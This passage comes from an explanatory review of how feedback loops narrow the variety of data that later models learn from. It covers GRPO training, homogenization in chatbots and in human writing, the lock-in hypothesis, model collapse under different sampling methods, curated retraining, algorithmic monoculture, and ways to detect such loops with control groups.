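Reducing the number of groups with no variance in reward does not always help. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to follow a group conversation and decide at each point whether to speak or stay silent. Speaking was the right choice at about 13 percent of the points. When they used GRPO, all the sampled answers received the same reward in about 15 of every 16 groups.

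Mendi and Bent then raised the temperature from 0.8 to 1.0, doubled the group size from 8 to 16 and trained for 250 rounds instead of 150. The share of groups without variance fell to about 3 in 16, and they estimate that this increased the usable training signal five- to tenfold. But performance on held-out conversations levelled off at about the same point as before. The test covered only 60 items, so it could have missed a small improvement.

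Part of the increase in mixed groups comes from the larger group size and would occur even if the model's answers stayed the same. At a success rate of 0.99, for example, going from eight to 16 answers per group raises the chance of a mixed group from 8 to 15 percent. Mendi and Bent also point out that the model still received no signal when all its attempts made the same mistake.

The extra variation may also have been mostly noise from the higher temperature. If the model wrongly stays silent in 15 attempts and happens to speak in the 16th, GRPO strongly reinforces the 16th. But the reasoning in that attempt may not help the model recognize the next time it should speak.

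## Chatbots and the people they learn from

Developers train chatbots with automatic checkers, but also on text that people publish and on people's judgements of which answers are better. If those people have picked up ideas from chatbots, the next model may learn from a narrower range of views. For that to happen, models must give similar answers, people must adopt them, people's writing and judgements must become more alike, and later models must learn from the result. Researchers have good evidence that models give similar answers, but almost none that this process has made later models worse.

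### Similar answers from different models

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 language models on 100 open-ended requests based on real conversations with chatbots. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers turned the answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together, and calculated the cosine similarity of each pair, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. In 79 percent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were also alike, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Two models from the Qwen family wrote an identical motto for a social media page about success and wealth.

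Answers to unrelated requests had similarities of only 0.1 to 0.2, but Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, consider this comparison too easy because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. They looked instead at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as one calling time a river and another calling it a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20 to 32 percent of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61 percent of all same-request pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. The models do repeat themselves, but less than the original comparison suggests.

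Neither study had human answers for comparison. In data from 43 of the original models, 90 percent of metaphors about time involved a river, but people have used that metaphor since antiquity and might also use it often.

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compares 1,039 short essays that people wrote for 195 debates in the *New York Times* with five leading models' answers to the same questions. Among the human essays, 65.3 percent made a main argument that no other essay in the debate largely shared. The figure for the models was 3.4 percent. Asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended basic hygiene without excessive worry about germs, an argument that only two of the nine human writers made. The newspaper had invited its contributors, and editors may have chosen people who disagreed, so a random group of people might have repeated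 one another more.

Asking for varied answers raised the share of unique arguments to between 45 and 82 percent, depending on the model, but each model typically covered only about half of the distinct human arguments. Together, the five models covered 98 percent of the arguments that several people had made and 68 percent of those that only one person had made.

### Chatbots compared with web search

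In September 2026, the University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* warned of "knowledge collapse", the economist Andrew Peterson's term for a future in which people increasingly reach human knowledge through a narrow selection of views. The announcement concerned *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), in which Wright, Masud and colleagues gave 27 models 200 differently worded prompts on each of 155 topics. They broke the answers into about 70 million claims, grouped claims with the same meaning, and calculated the effective number of different claims from the entropy.

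Every model provided less variety than the top 40 Google results for the same topics. GPT-5, the most varied model, had an effective number of 2,621 claims per topic, compared with 3,110 for the web pages. The university says that GPT-5 gives at least 18.7 percent less varied information than Google, but GPT-5's figure is only about 15.7 percent lower. The 18.7 percent is how much higher Google's figure is than GPT-5's.

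The announcement also leaves out the more encouraging result that variety increased over about three years of model releases in every family except Qwen. Letting models look up web pages raised variety by about 70 percent on average, although Wright and colleagues warn that this benefit could disappear if AI-generated text fills those pages. Larger models gave less varied information than smaller ones, possibly because they memorize more.

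### What people take from chatbots

Similar answers matter less if people ignore or rewrite them. In an early experiment on this question, Doshi and Hauser (2024, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*) asked 293 people to each write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, another could ask GPT-4 for one opening idea, and a third could ask for up to five. About 88 percent of those with access to GPT-4 used it.

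Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had received help. Compared with unaided stories, those by writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1 percent higher for novelty and 9.0 percent higher for usefulness, which included how likely a publisher would be to develop the story. The least creative writers gained most. But the stories became more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, a story's similarity to the rest of its group rose by 0.87 points with one idea available and 0.72 with five. These increases are small, but they equal about a tenth of the range of scores among the unaided stories. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer benefits from the ideas while readers as a whole get less variety.

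Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024), in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, found an increase in variety instead. More than 800 people saw example ideas and then suggested creative uses for everyday objects such as a tire. The control group saw only examples from earlier participants, while in other groups a few or many of the examples came from ChatGPT. Each person's idea could become an example for the next person, so the researchers could follow ideas through a chain of people.

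In Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment, ideas became more varied across the group when participants saw many AI examples, and that variety grew faster, but individual ideas were no more creative. Participants were shown AI ideas, whereas Doshi and Hauser's writers could ask for one and build a story on it. The comparison groups also differed. Ashkinaze and colleagues' control group drew repeatedly on its own earlier ideas, so ChatGPT may have added new ideas to a chain that would otherwise have become less varied. The experiment did not retrain ChatGPT on the participants' ideas, so it doesn't show whether ChatGPT would have kept supplying new ones.

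What people adopt from a chatbot may depend on which decisions they leave to it. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, examined 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning competitions. Many of the programs set a random seed, a number that makes their random choices repeatable. Programmers generally treat the choice of number as unimportant, and many pick 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs with a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42 percent when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 to 92 percent by May 2026.

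Variable names and routine code for loading and plotting data also became more alike, even among contestants who had competed before ChatGPT. But Burtch found no significant change over time in the variety of approaches to the problems, although approaches were slightly more alike in contests with more signs of AI use. Contestants' choice of machine-learning algorithms did not converge either. Burtch suggests that people tell the assistant which method to use but not which random seed. Contests reward original solutions, however, and a programmer who only wants a bug fixed may let the assistant choose the method too.

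Inexperience may also lead people to delegate more. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) cites research in which students who had enjoyed writing before using AI tended to add their own thinking to its output, while those who had struggled with writing were more likely to adopt the output wholesale.

### Have people become more alike?

These experiments mostly measure work that people produced while seeing AI suggestions, so they don't show whether the same people would write or think more alike without the suggestions. Studies of ordinary writing could capture such a lasting change, but they usually can't separate it from the effects of direct chatbot use. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), for instance, finds that academic writing since the arrival of chatbots carries fainter traces of the writers' native languages. Having a language model rewrite the texts weakened these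 traces further. The study did not test whether people who only read AI text also change how they write.

Even the basic measurement of similarity can mislead. Fengming Liu had reported that comments by conservative Reddit users became more alike after December 2022, relative to their earlier trend, while those of liberal users changed much less. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, overturn that finding by showing that the embeddings gave longer comments higher similarity scores regardless of topic. When they cut the same 20,000 comments to 150 words and then to 10, average similarity fell from 0.968 to 0.904, a drop eight times the size of the reported change.

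Conservative users' comments shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stayed about that length. This pattern made the comments seem to grow more varied and then turn towards uniformity. To check this, Liu and Shu replaced every comment with a random one of similar length from any group and period. The random comments reproduced 81 percent of the apparent difference between conservatives and liberals, and the difference was no longer significant once length was taken into account. Changes in length also produced an apparent convergence of answers on technical Stack Exchange sites after ChatGPT's release.

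Liu and Shu still treat the effect in Doshi and Hauser's experiment as genuine, and they show that a common correction to the similarity measure can wrongly reverse it. Other large studies suggest that style changes more than substance. According to *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), Sourati and colleagues studied 880,000 texts and found that language models made writing more uniform and less complex but left the core content the same.

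### Narrower scientific topics

Research topics may narrow too. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to find papers that used AI methods and placed all the papers in a mathematical space by topic. They measured the breadth of a batch of papers as the distance from its centre to its farthest paper. Batches of AI papers were 4.63 percent narrower than batches of other papers, and the difference appeared in all six sciences.

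Papers that cited the same AI paper cited one another 22 percent less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Individual scientists who used AI seemed to benefit, publishing about three times as many papers and receiving nearly five times as many citations as those who did not. Hao and colleagues found that AI research clusters where data are plentiful. If this research produces still more data in those areas, the imbalance could reinforce itself, but they did not test this.

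The study provides little evidence about chatbots, because most of the AI methods in it are older techniques, such as programs that classify images, and its analysis of recent generative AI is preliminary. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. AI papers made up only 0.75 percent of the total, so a narrower range among them doesn't show that science as a whole has become narrower.

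### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model how a chatbot and its users learn from each other. They propose that this feedback can lead a population to settle on false beliefs that new evidence hardly changes. In their mathematical model, one chatbot and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. Each user repeatedly measures the number with random error and keeps a private average of the results. The user then combines this average with the chatbot's latest belief to form an overall belief. The chatbot learns from every user's overall belief and reports its own belief back to the users. Users do not communicate with one another.

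Confidence in each belief is measured by its precision, which is 1 divided by its variance. The chatbot multiplies the precision of every user's belief by a trust weight λ₁, and users multiply the precision of the chatbot's belief by λ₂. Suppose a user's private average is 10 with a precision of 4, while the chatbot reports 20 with a precision of 40. If λ₂ is 0.1, the chatbot's belief counts as if it had a precision of 4. The user's combined belief is then 15, with a precision of 8.

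Double counting causes the trouble. The chatbot's belief already includes what the user told it earlier, but the user treats it as independent evidence. The chatbot then learns from the user's more confident belief in the same way. Suppose there are 101 agents (one chatbot and 100 users) and both trust weights are 0.1. One user's evidence enters the chatbot's belief at a tenth of its weight, and each of the 100 users takes in a tenth of that. Together they now hold 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 times the original weight, so the evidence has come back at full strength. In general, each round trip multiplies it by

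(N − 1)λ₁λ₂.

Lock-in begins when this product exceeds 1. With trust weights of 0.09 it is 0.81, so repeated evidence loses weight with each round trip and the combined beliefs approach the truth. With weights of 0.11 it is 1.21, and after ten round trips the evidence has almost seven times its original weight. New measurements arrive at a steady rate and can't keep up with this growth, so errors in the earliest ones stay in everyone's combined belief while confidence keeps rising. When Qiu and colleagues simulated a product of 1.1, all 15 runs settled on a false value.

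The theorem is stated in terms of the private average, but it should be read as a claim about the combined belief. A private average always approaches the truth as measurements accumulate, whatever the chatbot reports. The users therefore still have the information that would correct the error, but it barely influences what they believe.

The theorem also doesn't specify the size of the error. If the 100 users' measurement errors are independent and both weights are 0.11, the model's equations imply that the final belief typically misses the truth by only 2 or 3 percent of the error in a single measurement, because the average of the early data from 100 people is already quite accurate. Lock-in would do more damage if the truth later changed, because the population would hardly respond to new measurements.

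Having millions of users may not make the threshold easy to cross, because people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows, as Qiu and colleagues note. If the chatbot gives each of 100 users a weight of 0.01, the weights add up to 1 and the product equals λ₂. Lock-in then requires users to trust the chatbot's belief more than their own. The model leaves out fact-checking and anything the chatbot learns independently of its users, both of which could make lock-in less likely.

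### A simulation with 100 agents

Qiu and colleagues then replaced the numbers with opinions. They had GPT-4.1 Nano, a small language model, play 100 people who held different views on a question from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. The same model also played an authority that summarized all 100 opinions and sent the summary back to them. The simulated people believed that the authority had expertise, although its only information was their opinions. After each round they revised their opinions, and another model placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

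The researchers tested four topics, including whether population decline would benefit future generations. Opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9 every time. The group began with two opposing camps on the legacy of US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, and its average was near 0.5. After 200 rounds, nearly everyone was close to 0.9.

Real people might not behave this way. The simulated people received no new evidence from outside the group, and one language model played all of them, so its tendencies may have made their opinions converge. The simulation shows that an authority with no knowledge of its own can produce agreement under these conditions, but it doesn't show how often those conditions occur.

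### Evidence from real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop in real use by analysing WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models on a third-party website over 12 months. They removed 97,809 conversations that shared an opening with many others, since most of these probably came from automated programs. From the rest they extracted about 5.4 million concepts and arranged them in a tree, with broad groups branching into more specific concepts. Their main analysis covered the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion, which they call value-laden.

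Their main measure of variety takes pairs of concepts from users' messages and finds the smallest branch of a concept tree that contains both. A pair scores 0 if the concepts are identical and 1 if only the whole tree contains both. In a tree of a million concepts, a set of messages would score 0.5 if the smallest branch shared by each pair had 1,000 concepts.

The variety of value-laden concepts fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. Across all concepts, variety fell in both groups. Qiu and colleagues suggest that people may have moved different kinds of tasks to different models, but they don't think this fully explains the difference in value-laden concepts.

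The researchers also looked for sudden changes in the trend when the website switched to a new version of a model. Most other influences change gradually, so a sudden turn would suggest that the new version caused it. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches in the data. Other measures gave mixed results for one switch, the last GPT-3.5 update.

A sudden turn could also happen because different people started using the site. To check this, the researchers followed the most active 1 percent of users and adjusted for other influences, such as language and time. All six estimates, which used different measures or selections of data, pointed to less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant, and the estimate based on the main measure was not one of them (p = 0.07).

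Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they aren't certain why variety dropped. A new version of a chatbot may answer differently or handle some tasks better, which could change what people ask for without changing their beliefs. The analysis also doesn't show that the new versions had learned from users whose views earlier versions had narrowed.

### The weakest link

The least supported part of the loop is the claim that later models have become worse because people became more alike, which none of these studies measures. Wright and colleagues found rising variety, which suggests that any such effect has so far been weaker than improvements in the models. Even a fall in variety would be hard to interpret, because reinforcement learning can narrow a model's answers and AI-written web pages can carry an earlier model's output into training data, even if people's own views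 don't change.

Kim and colleagues found that evaluators meant to reflect human preferences favoured common arguments and AI-written essays, so training on such judgements could make those arguments even more common. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers and compared them with the scores of reward models, which developers use to grade answers during training. The scores matched human ratings less well when people disagreed or considered the answers about equally good. Training could therefore favour one answer even where people's preferences vary.

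A direct test would train two otherwise identical models, one on writing by people who use chatbots and the other on writing by similar people who don't. Finding the second group's writing may already be difficult. When Schaeffer and colleagues paid for a small set of human answers to compare with the models', they suspected that language models had written most of the supposedly human answers.

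## When lost variety harms later learning and when it does not

The seven cases differ in what narrows the data, how strong the evidence is that this harmed a later model, and whether the lost variety can be restored.

| Optimizer | Source process | What narrows the data | Evidence that later learning suffered | Reversible? | Outside data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controllers and pricing software | Machines, customers | Repeating one price or control rule | Strong proofs and simulations, little from real firms | Yes, by varying the action | Some, such as manufacturers' specifications |
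| Breeding programmes | Crops, herds | Choosing a few related parents | Strong in simulations, partial in the field | Only with stored or outside stock, once a variant is gone | Gene banks, other breeds |
| Hospital risk models | Patients and clinicians | Treatment that prevents the predicted event | Proofs, and simulations using real admissions | Yes, but leaving patients unscored may harm them | Records from before deployment |
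| Recommender systems | Users, creators | Showing some items far more than others | One large direct experiment, many simulations | Mostly, unless creators have stopped making new work | Little, unless some users get random recommendations |
| Generative models | Earlier models | Sampling error, low temperature | Strong in small models, none in frontier models | Yes, while the original data survive | Plenty of text from before chatbots |
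| Reinforcement learning of language models | The model itself | Reinforcing answers that are already common | Many experiments, but researchers disagree | Yes, from a saved copy of the base model | Solutions from people or stronger models |
| Chatbots | Their users | People adopting similar phrases and ideas | Almost none | Unknown | Older text, people who don't use chatbots |

Only recommender systems have had a direct test in a working product, Google's short-video experiment.

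### Five conditions for harm

Lost variety is most likely to harm an optimizer that supplies most of its own data. A language model in reinforcement learning, for example, writes every answer it trains on. The risk is much lower when a developer adds some generated pages to a large archive of human text. Still, reinforcement learning usually makes a model better at solving problems in one attempt, so supplying all the data does not necessarily cause harm.

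Losing variation harms later learning only if the variation was also informative. Google's experiment meets this condition, because exploratory data produced a better model. The disappearance of random seeds other than 42 on Kaggle does not, since a coding assistant had nothing useful to learn from them.

If an optimizer has already found the best option for present conditions, losing variety does harm only if the target or the environment later changes. Corn breeders had little reason to value ordinary cytoplasm until a new strain of blight arrived. Arithmetic doesn't change, so a model that has settled on one sound method of long division may never need another. But if the optimizer stopped learning too early, the harm begins immediately. A seller stuck at the wrong price loses money even if demand never changes.

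Recovering a gene variant that a herd has lost is hard, but a seller can easily restore variety in prices by trying a new one tomorrow. The seller has to notice the problem first, however, and may never look for one if their forecasts keep coming true.

Finally, each pass through the loop can amplify errors or reduce them. The music service that strongly favoured popular songs amplified its early mistake, while retraining in the first hospital example reduced the model's errors. Even once that model was stable, its use kept the hospital's data from showing the risk patients would face without treatment. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never contradict them.

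Harm always requires that the missing variation was informative and that no other source supplied it. The other four conditions are not always needed, but they affect how fast the harm grows and how long it lasts. A closed breeding programme comes close to meeting all five, yet cattle have so far kept improving, partly because generations have become shorter.

### Sampling and top answers

Whether errors grow can depend on how a model chooses an answer from the probabilities it assigns. Taori and Hashimoto examined this in *Data Feedback Loops*, using the example of software that tags photographs. Suppose the training data contains 900 photos of female healthcare workers, 600 of them nurses and 300 doctors, and nothing in the pictures reveals which is which. A model that always gives its top answer tags every new photo "nurse". It is right 67 percent of the time, the highest accuracy possible.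 But if people post 900 new photos with these tags and developers add them to the training data, the share tagged "nurse" rises from 67 to 83 percent.

A model that samples tags in proportion to their predicted probabilities labels a random two-thirds of the new photos "nurse" and the rest "doctor". Only 56 percent of these tags are correct, but the share of photos tagged "nurse" in the data stays at 67 percent.

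Taori and Hashimoto derived a limit on how far such a bias can grow. Let δ be the most that a model's answers can add to the bias already in its training data. In each round, people label m new examples and the model labels k. If the training data have drifted by b, the model's labels drift by up to b + δ. The mixture stops drifting when

b = (b + δ) × k/(m + k),

which gives b = δk/m. The model's answers are then off by b + δ, or

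δ(m + k)/m.

If δ is 2 percentage points, the answers can drift by at most 10 points when the model labels 80 percent of the new data, and by at most 4 points when it labels half. The possible drift rises steadily with the model's share of the data, with no threshold at one half. These limits apply if δ doesn't grow with the dataset. δ is zero for a perfect sampler but may be large for a model that gives top answers.

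Taori and Hashimoto then ran the loop on three tasks. In one, half of the pictures showed dogs, and a classifier labelled new pictures with its top answer. Over 90 rounds, the share it labelled as dogs rose by 0.8 percentage points when it labelled 80 percent of the new data, and by 0.3 points when it labelled half. Its accuracy improved because the dataset was growing. They attribute the stability to a conjecture about networks that fit their training data almost perfectly. Under this conjecture, when such a network can't tell certain cases apart, its answers tend to match the proportions in its training data, even if it always gives its top answer instead of sampling.

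The results were worse when a model had to identify activities in photographs and the people taking part. For activities in which about 70 percent of the people were women, the first model labelled 90 percent as female. After 16 rounds, that share rose to 97 percent when the model supplied 80 percent of the new data and to 95 percent when it supplied half. For activities with mostly men, the share labelled female fell below 10 percent. The theoretical limit was not useful here, because an initial error of 20 points put it above 100 percent.

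For the third task, GPT-2 completed sentences for 13 rounds. The average number of quotation marks per completion, a sign of repetition, rose from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search but only from 0.4 to 0.6 with nucleus sampling, which picks at random from the more likely words. Toxic completions did not become more common with either method. With beam search, their share fell from about 14.5 to 11.5 percent, compared with 23 percent in the original dataset, so a model's drift can also be desirable.

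Taori and Hashimoto tried to stabilize beam search by training GPT-2 five times as long, so that it would fit its data closely and behave more like a sampler. This reduced the final number of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8. But few developers would accept the resulting model, because its perplexity on new text rose from 32 to 599 and a quarter of its five-word sequences came straight from the training data.

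In the experiments, the model could change only the labels or completions, while new photos and prompts always came from the original source. The results therefore can't show what happens when the loop removes whole kinds of input, as can occur when users leave a recommender system.

### Later tests of sampling

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, tested the advantage of sampling in a harsher loop. They trained two small models on Wikipedia articles, then retrained each nine times on its own continuations of those articles. Lower perplexity is better:

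| How the model chose words | SmolLM2, start → end | GPT-2, start → end |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most probable word | 13.4 → 90.2 | 29.3 → 82.7 |
| Beam search | 13.4 → 88.9 | 29.3 → 78.1 |
| Sampling at a temperature of 0.9 | 13.4 → 23.7 | 29.2 → 44.6 |
| Sampling at a temperature of 1 | 13.4 → 14.8 | 29.3 → 58.6 |

Every form of sampling did better than top answers. For SmolLM2, sampling at a temperature of 1, which uses the model's predicted probabilities unchanged, nearly prevented the decline. For GPT-2, it was the worst form of sampling, and a score for resemblance to human text fell from 90 to 7 out of 100. GPT-2 is the weaker model, and a likely explanation is that sampling at this temperature preserves a model's mistakes about rare words along with its knowledge.

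The random draws also have to be new each time. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) found that vLLM, a popular program for running language models, can use the same draws for every text in a batch if the developer sets one random seed. If the seed stays the same in the next generation, the draws repeat. Training makes the words that were chosen by luck more probable, and the same draws then favor them by a wider margin. With the same seed throughout, the share of distinct four-word sequences in one model's output fell from 98 to 15 percent in three generations. It stayed at about 95 percent when the seed changed each generation, and above 99 percent when every text had its own seed.

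Data from one published collapse experiment contain repetition consistent with this fault, so software settings may have caused some of the reported collapse. Even with fresh draws, three of the eight models that Liu and Han tested became incoherent while their diversity scores stayed high.

A temperature slightly below 1 may be enough for social bias to grow. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) repeatedly trained a small model on biographies it generated at a temperature of 0.9. When each biography began with real text, a score for the gap in how well the model recognized men's and women's occupations rose from 13.2 to 19.4 in five rounds. When the model wrote whole biographies after seeing examples, the score peaked at 18.8 and then fell back to 13.5.

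Proskurina and colleagues argue that bias grows before ordinary measures reveal a problem, because perplexity kept improving. But they measured perplexity on each round's own training data, and generated text is often easier to predict. The model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 42 to 32 percent in the same five rounds, so an ordinary measure did show damage. The experiment did not test a temperature of 1, so it does not show whether the lower temperature was responsible.

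### When narrowing helps

Discarding variety can improve a model if the method for choosing what to discard is reliable. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own output. A second network, the verifier, picked the most realistic tenth of the images for each digit. The generator reached 21.2 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on 60,000 real images. Without the verifier, quality deteriorated severely.

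The best verifier had learned from the 60,000 real images, so its yes-or-no decisions gave the generator information from outside the loop. Verifiers trained on fewer images led to an early plateau or even a decline.

Yi and colleagues prove, for a simple statistical model, that the loop eventually converges to the verifier's estimate of the true value. Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 11, and each round halves the distance between the model's estimate and the verifier's. A model that starts at 8 moves to 9.5, 10.25 and then 10.63. Its error falls from 2 to 0.25 in two rounds and then grows towards 1, so it ends up more accurate than it began but less accurate than it was after two rounds.

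People also filter the data when they choose which generated images to keep. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four versions of each picture, and one public dataset contains only versions that users selected for enlargement. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) shows that repeated training on such choices steers a model towards what people prefer, even though nobody gives it explicit scores.

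The same process can eliminate outputs that suit minority tastes. Suppose a generator produces styles A and B equally often, and users who see one of each choose A 73 percent of the time. If developers repeatedly retrain the generator on the outputs users choose from random pairs, A's share rises from 50 percent to 62, 72 and 82 percent in the first three rounds, and exceeds 99 percent within ten. Users would still choose B in 27 percent of direct comparisons, but the generator rarely produces it.

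In one experiment, Ferbach and colleagues kept images according to how confident a classifier was about their contents. They didn't select by category, but the mix of categories became increasingly uneven because the classifier was more confident about some than others. When two-thirds of each training set was real data, the mix stayed roughly even and the classifier's average confidence still improved.

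Those results assume that preferences stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies users who gradually come to like what the model shows them. An item with a large enough early lead can then take over completely, even if people would have preferred another item had they seen it more. Wei and colleagues prove that if developers mix in enough fixed reference data, the system reaches the same outcome from any starting point. Curation is therefore safer when the standard of judgement doesn't depend on the model.

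Games have such a standard. AlphaZero, a program that DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, without human games. The rules determined who won, however much its style of play changed, and each improvement gave it a stronger opponent to learn from. AlphaZero also added random noise when choosing moves, so it kept trying some that it rated poorly.

Lost variety can harm learning even when the rule for winning is fixed. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that trains only against its latest version can switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, beating the previous version each time without becoming harder to beat. It needs to train against older versions too.

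### Algorithmic monoculture

Organizations that rely on the same algorithm can be worse off for it even if nobody retrains it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. The firms choose in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available. Each firm can use a shared algorithm or its own recruiters, who are less accurate but make independent mistakes.

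Suppose two firms are hiring from a pool with one excellent candidate and many equally ordinary ones. The algorithm ranks the excellent candidate first 70 percent of the time and near the bottom otherwise. Each firm's recruiter independently ranks that candidate first 50 percent of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the excellent candidate 70 percent of the time. If both use their recruiters, this rises to 75 percent, because the second recruiter may pick the candidate when the first does not.

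Neither firm gains by being the only one to give up the algorithm. When both use it, each has a 35 percent chance of hiring the excellent candidate. If one firm switched to its recruiter while its rival kept the algorithm, its chance would fall to 32.5 percent. If both switched, each would have a 37.5 percent chance.

The loss may be small. In one example from Kleinberg and Raghavan, sharing the algorithm lowered the total value of the people hired by about 4 percent. In another, with three firms, each firm's average fell only from 0.552 to 0.551. Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026), in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, proved that the best possible total is at most twice what firms achieve when each acts in its own interest. The proof assumes, among other things, that rankings are more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one.

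Applicants face a different risk, which is being wrongly rejected by every employer. If five employers each wrongly reject a qualified person 20 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all five reject that person 0.03 percent of the time. If they all use the same algorithm with that error rate, the figure is 20 percent. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits Bommasani and colleagues with a measure of this kind of repeated exclusion. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) doubts that shared algorithms make systemic exclusion more likely and warns against "a quick analogy with agriculture". It gives more weight to the objection that using a single algorithm is worse from an informational point of view.

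As in farming, many decision-makers can make the same mistake at once (correlated failure) without a weakened training signal. The firms in the hiring model learn nothing from the people they hire, so there is no training signal to weaken. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) makes a similar distinction for writing assistants, between whether people share a model and whether their writing changes that model's later behaviour.

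The two problems can reinforce each other. If one bank refuses an applicant, a second bank may lend to that person and learn whether they repay. But if every bank uses the same algorithm, they all refuse, and none collects the data that would show whether the refusal was a mistake.

### One pattern or several

The best argument for a single pattern is mathematical. In each of the following four cases, success depends on differences that it tends to reduce. A breeder's gain from each cycle is proportional to the spread of breeding values. In the theory of Ferbach and colleagues, the average reward, suitably scaled, rises each round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. A seller's estimate of demand is more precise when past prices are more spread out. GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers with equal rewards.

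Performative prediction also offers a common way to describe these cases. It maps each deployed model to the data that result, whatever the mechanism, so it could describe shoppers as easily as patients. But in its basic form, the data depend only on the current model, so redeploying an old model always produces the same data as before. This may be reasonable for a hospital, where restoring an old model could restore the old pattern of care. It is wrong for a herd, because returning to an old selection rule doesn't bring back a lost gene variant. Researchers have extended the theory in several ways, but each extension adds assumptions that suit some cases better than others.

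Looser comparisons can hide such differences. *Culture in the Code* likens AI to German scientific forestry, which replaced mixed woodland with evenly spaced timber trees. Timber production rose at first, but the loss of undergrowth degraded the soil, and storms and disease did more damage. The trees suffered because they had depended on other species, and this explanation doesn't involve the foresters' ability to learn from their data. The example therefore supports a general warning about uniformity, but not a shared theory of learning loops.

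The evidence fits several mechanisms that share the constraint that no learner can find in its data what the data don't contain. This constraint doesn't predict which differences will disappear, how quickly, or whether retraining will bring them back. No published study appears to have used measurements from one of the seven cases to predict the size of the loss in another.

The cases also need different remedies. Randomly varying a heater's output can reveal how a room responds, but adding randomness to a language model's output won't restore a dialect the model can no longer produce. A music service can safely turn off recommendations for a few listeners, but a hospital that hides warnings from a few doctors may put patients at risk.

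## How to detect the loop in a running system

A model's accuracy can improve because its data are losing variety. Suppose 60 percent of a music service's users prefer pop and 40 percent prefer jazz. A model that predicts pop for everyone is right 60 percent of the time. If jazz fans leave until the split is 95 to 5, the same model is right 95 percent of the time, although it is still wrong about every remaining jazz fan. The entropy of users' preferences falls from 0.97 bits to 0.29.

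Measuring accuracy separately for each group would reveal the fault, because the model always scores 100 percent on pop fans and 0 percent on jazz fans. But the service has to know which groups to check, and a random test sample of 1,000 users now contains about 50 jazz fans, down from 400.

Test data from the same loop can also hide the problem. Companies often test a new recommender on records of what people chose under the old one, which favours systems that make similar suggestions. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (2021) cites research that used randomly chosen recommendations for comparison and found a strong correlation between the deployed model and new models trained or evaluated on its users' feedback.

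Many developers run drift detectors, programs that raise an alarm when incoming data change. An alarm doesn't identify the cause, which could be the recommender or a summer of unusually popular songs. Barboza (2026) notes in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* that most definitions of drift don't distinguish which part of the process behind the data has changed. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) introduces a detector, CB-PDD, for changes caused by a model's own predictions. However, its tests on three datasets used artificially added changes.

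### Control groups

The most direct way to find the cause is to choose some users at random before launch and never expose them to the optimizer. If the entropy of listening falls from 5 bits to 4 among exposed users and from 5 to 4.6 in this control group, the recommender accounts for about 0.6 bits of the fall. With only a before-and-after comparison of exposed users, an analyst would wrongly attribute the whole bit to the recommender. Variety can decline without its influence, as it did in the simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues when nobody took the recommendations.

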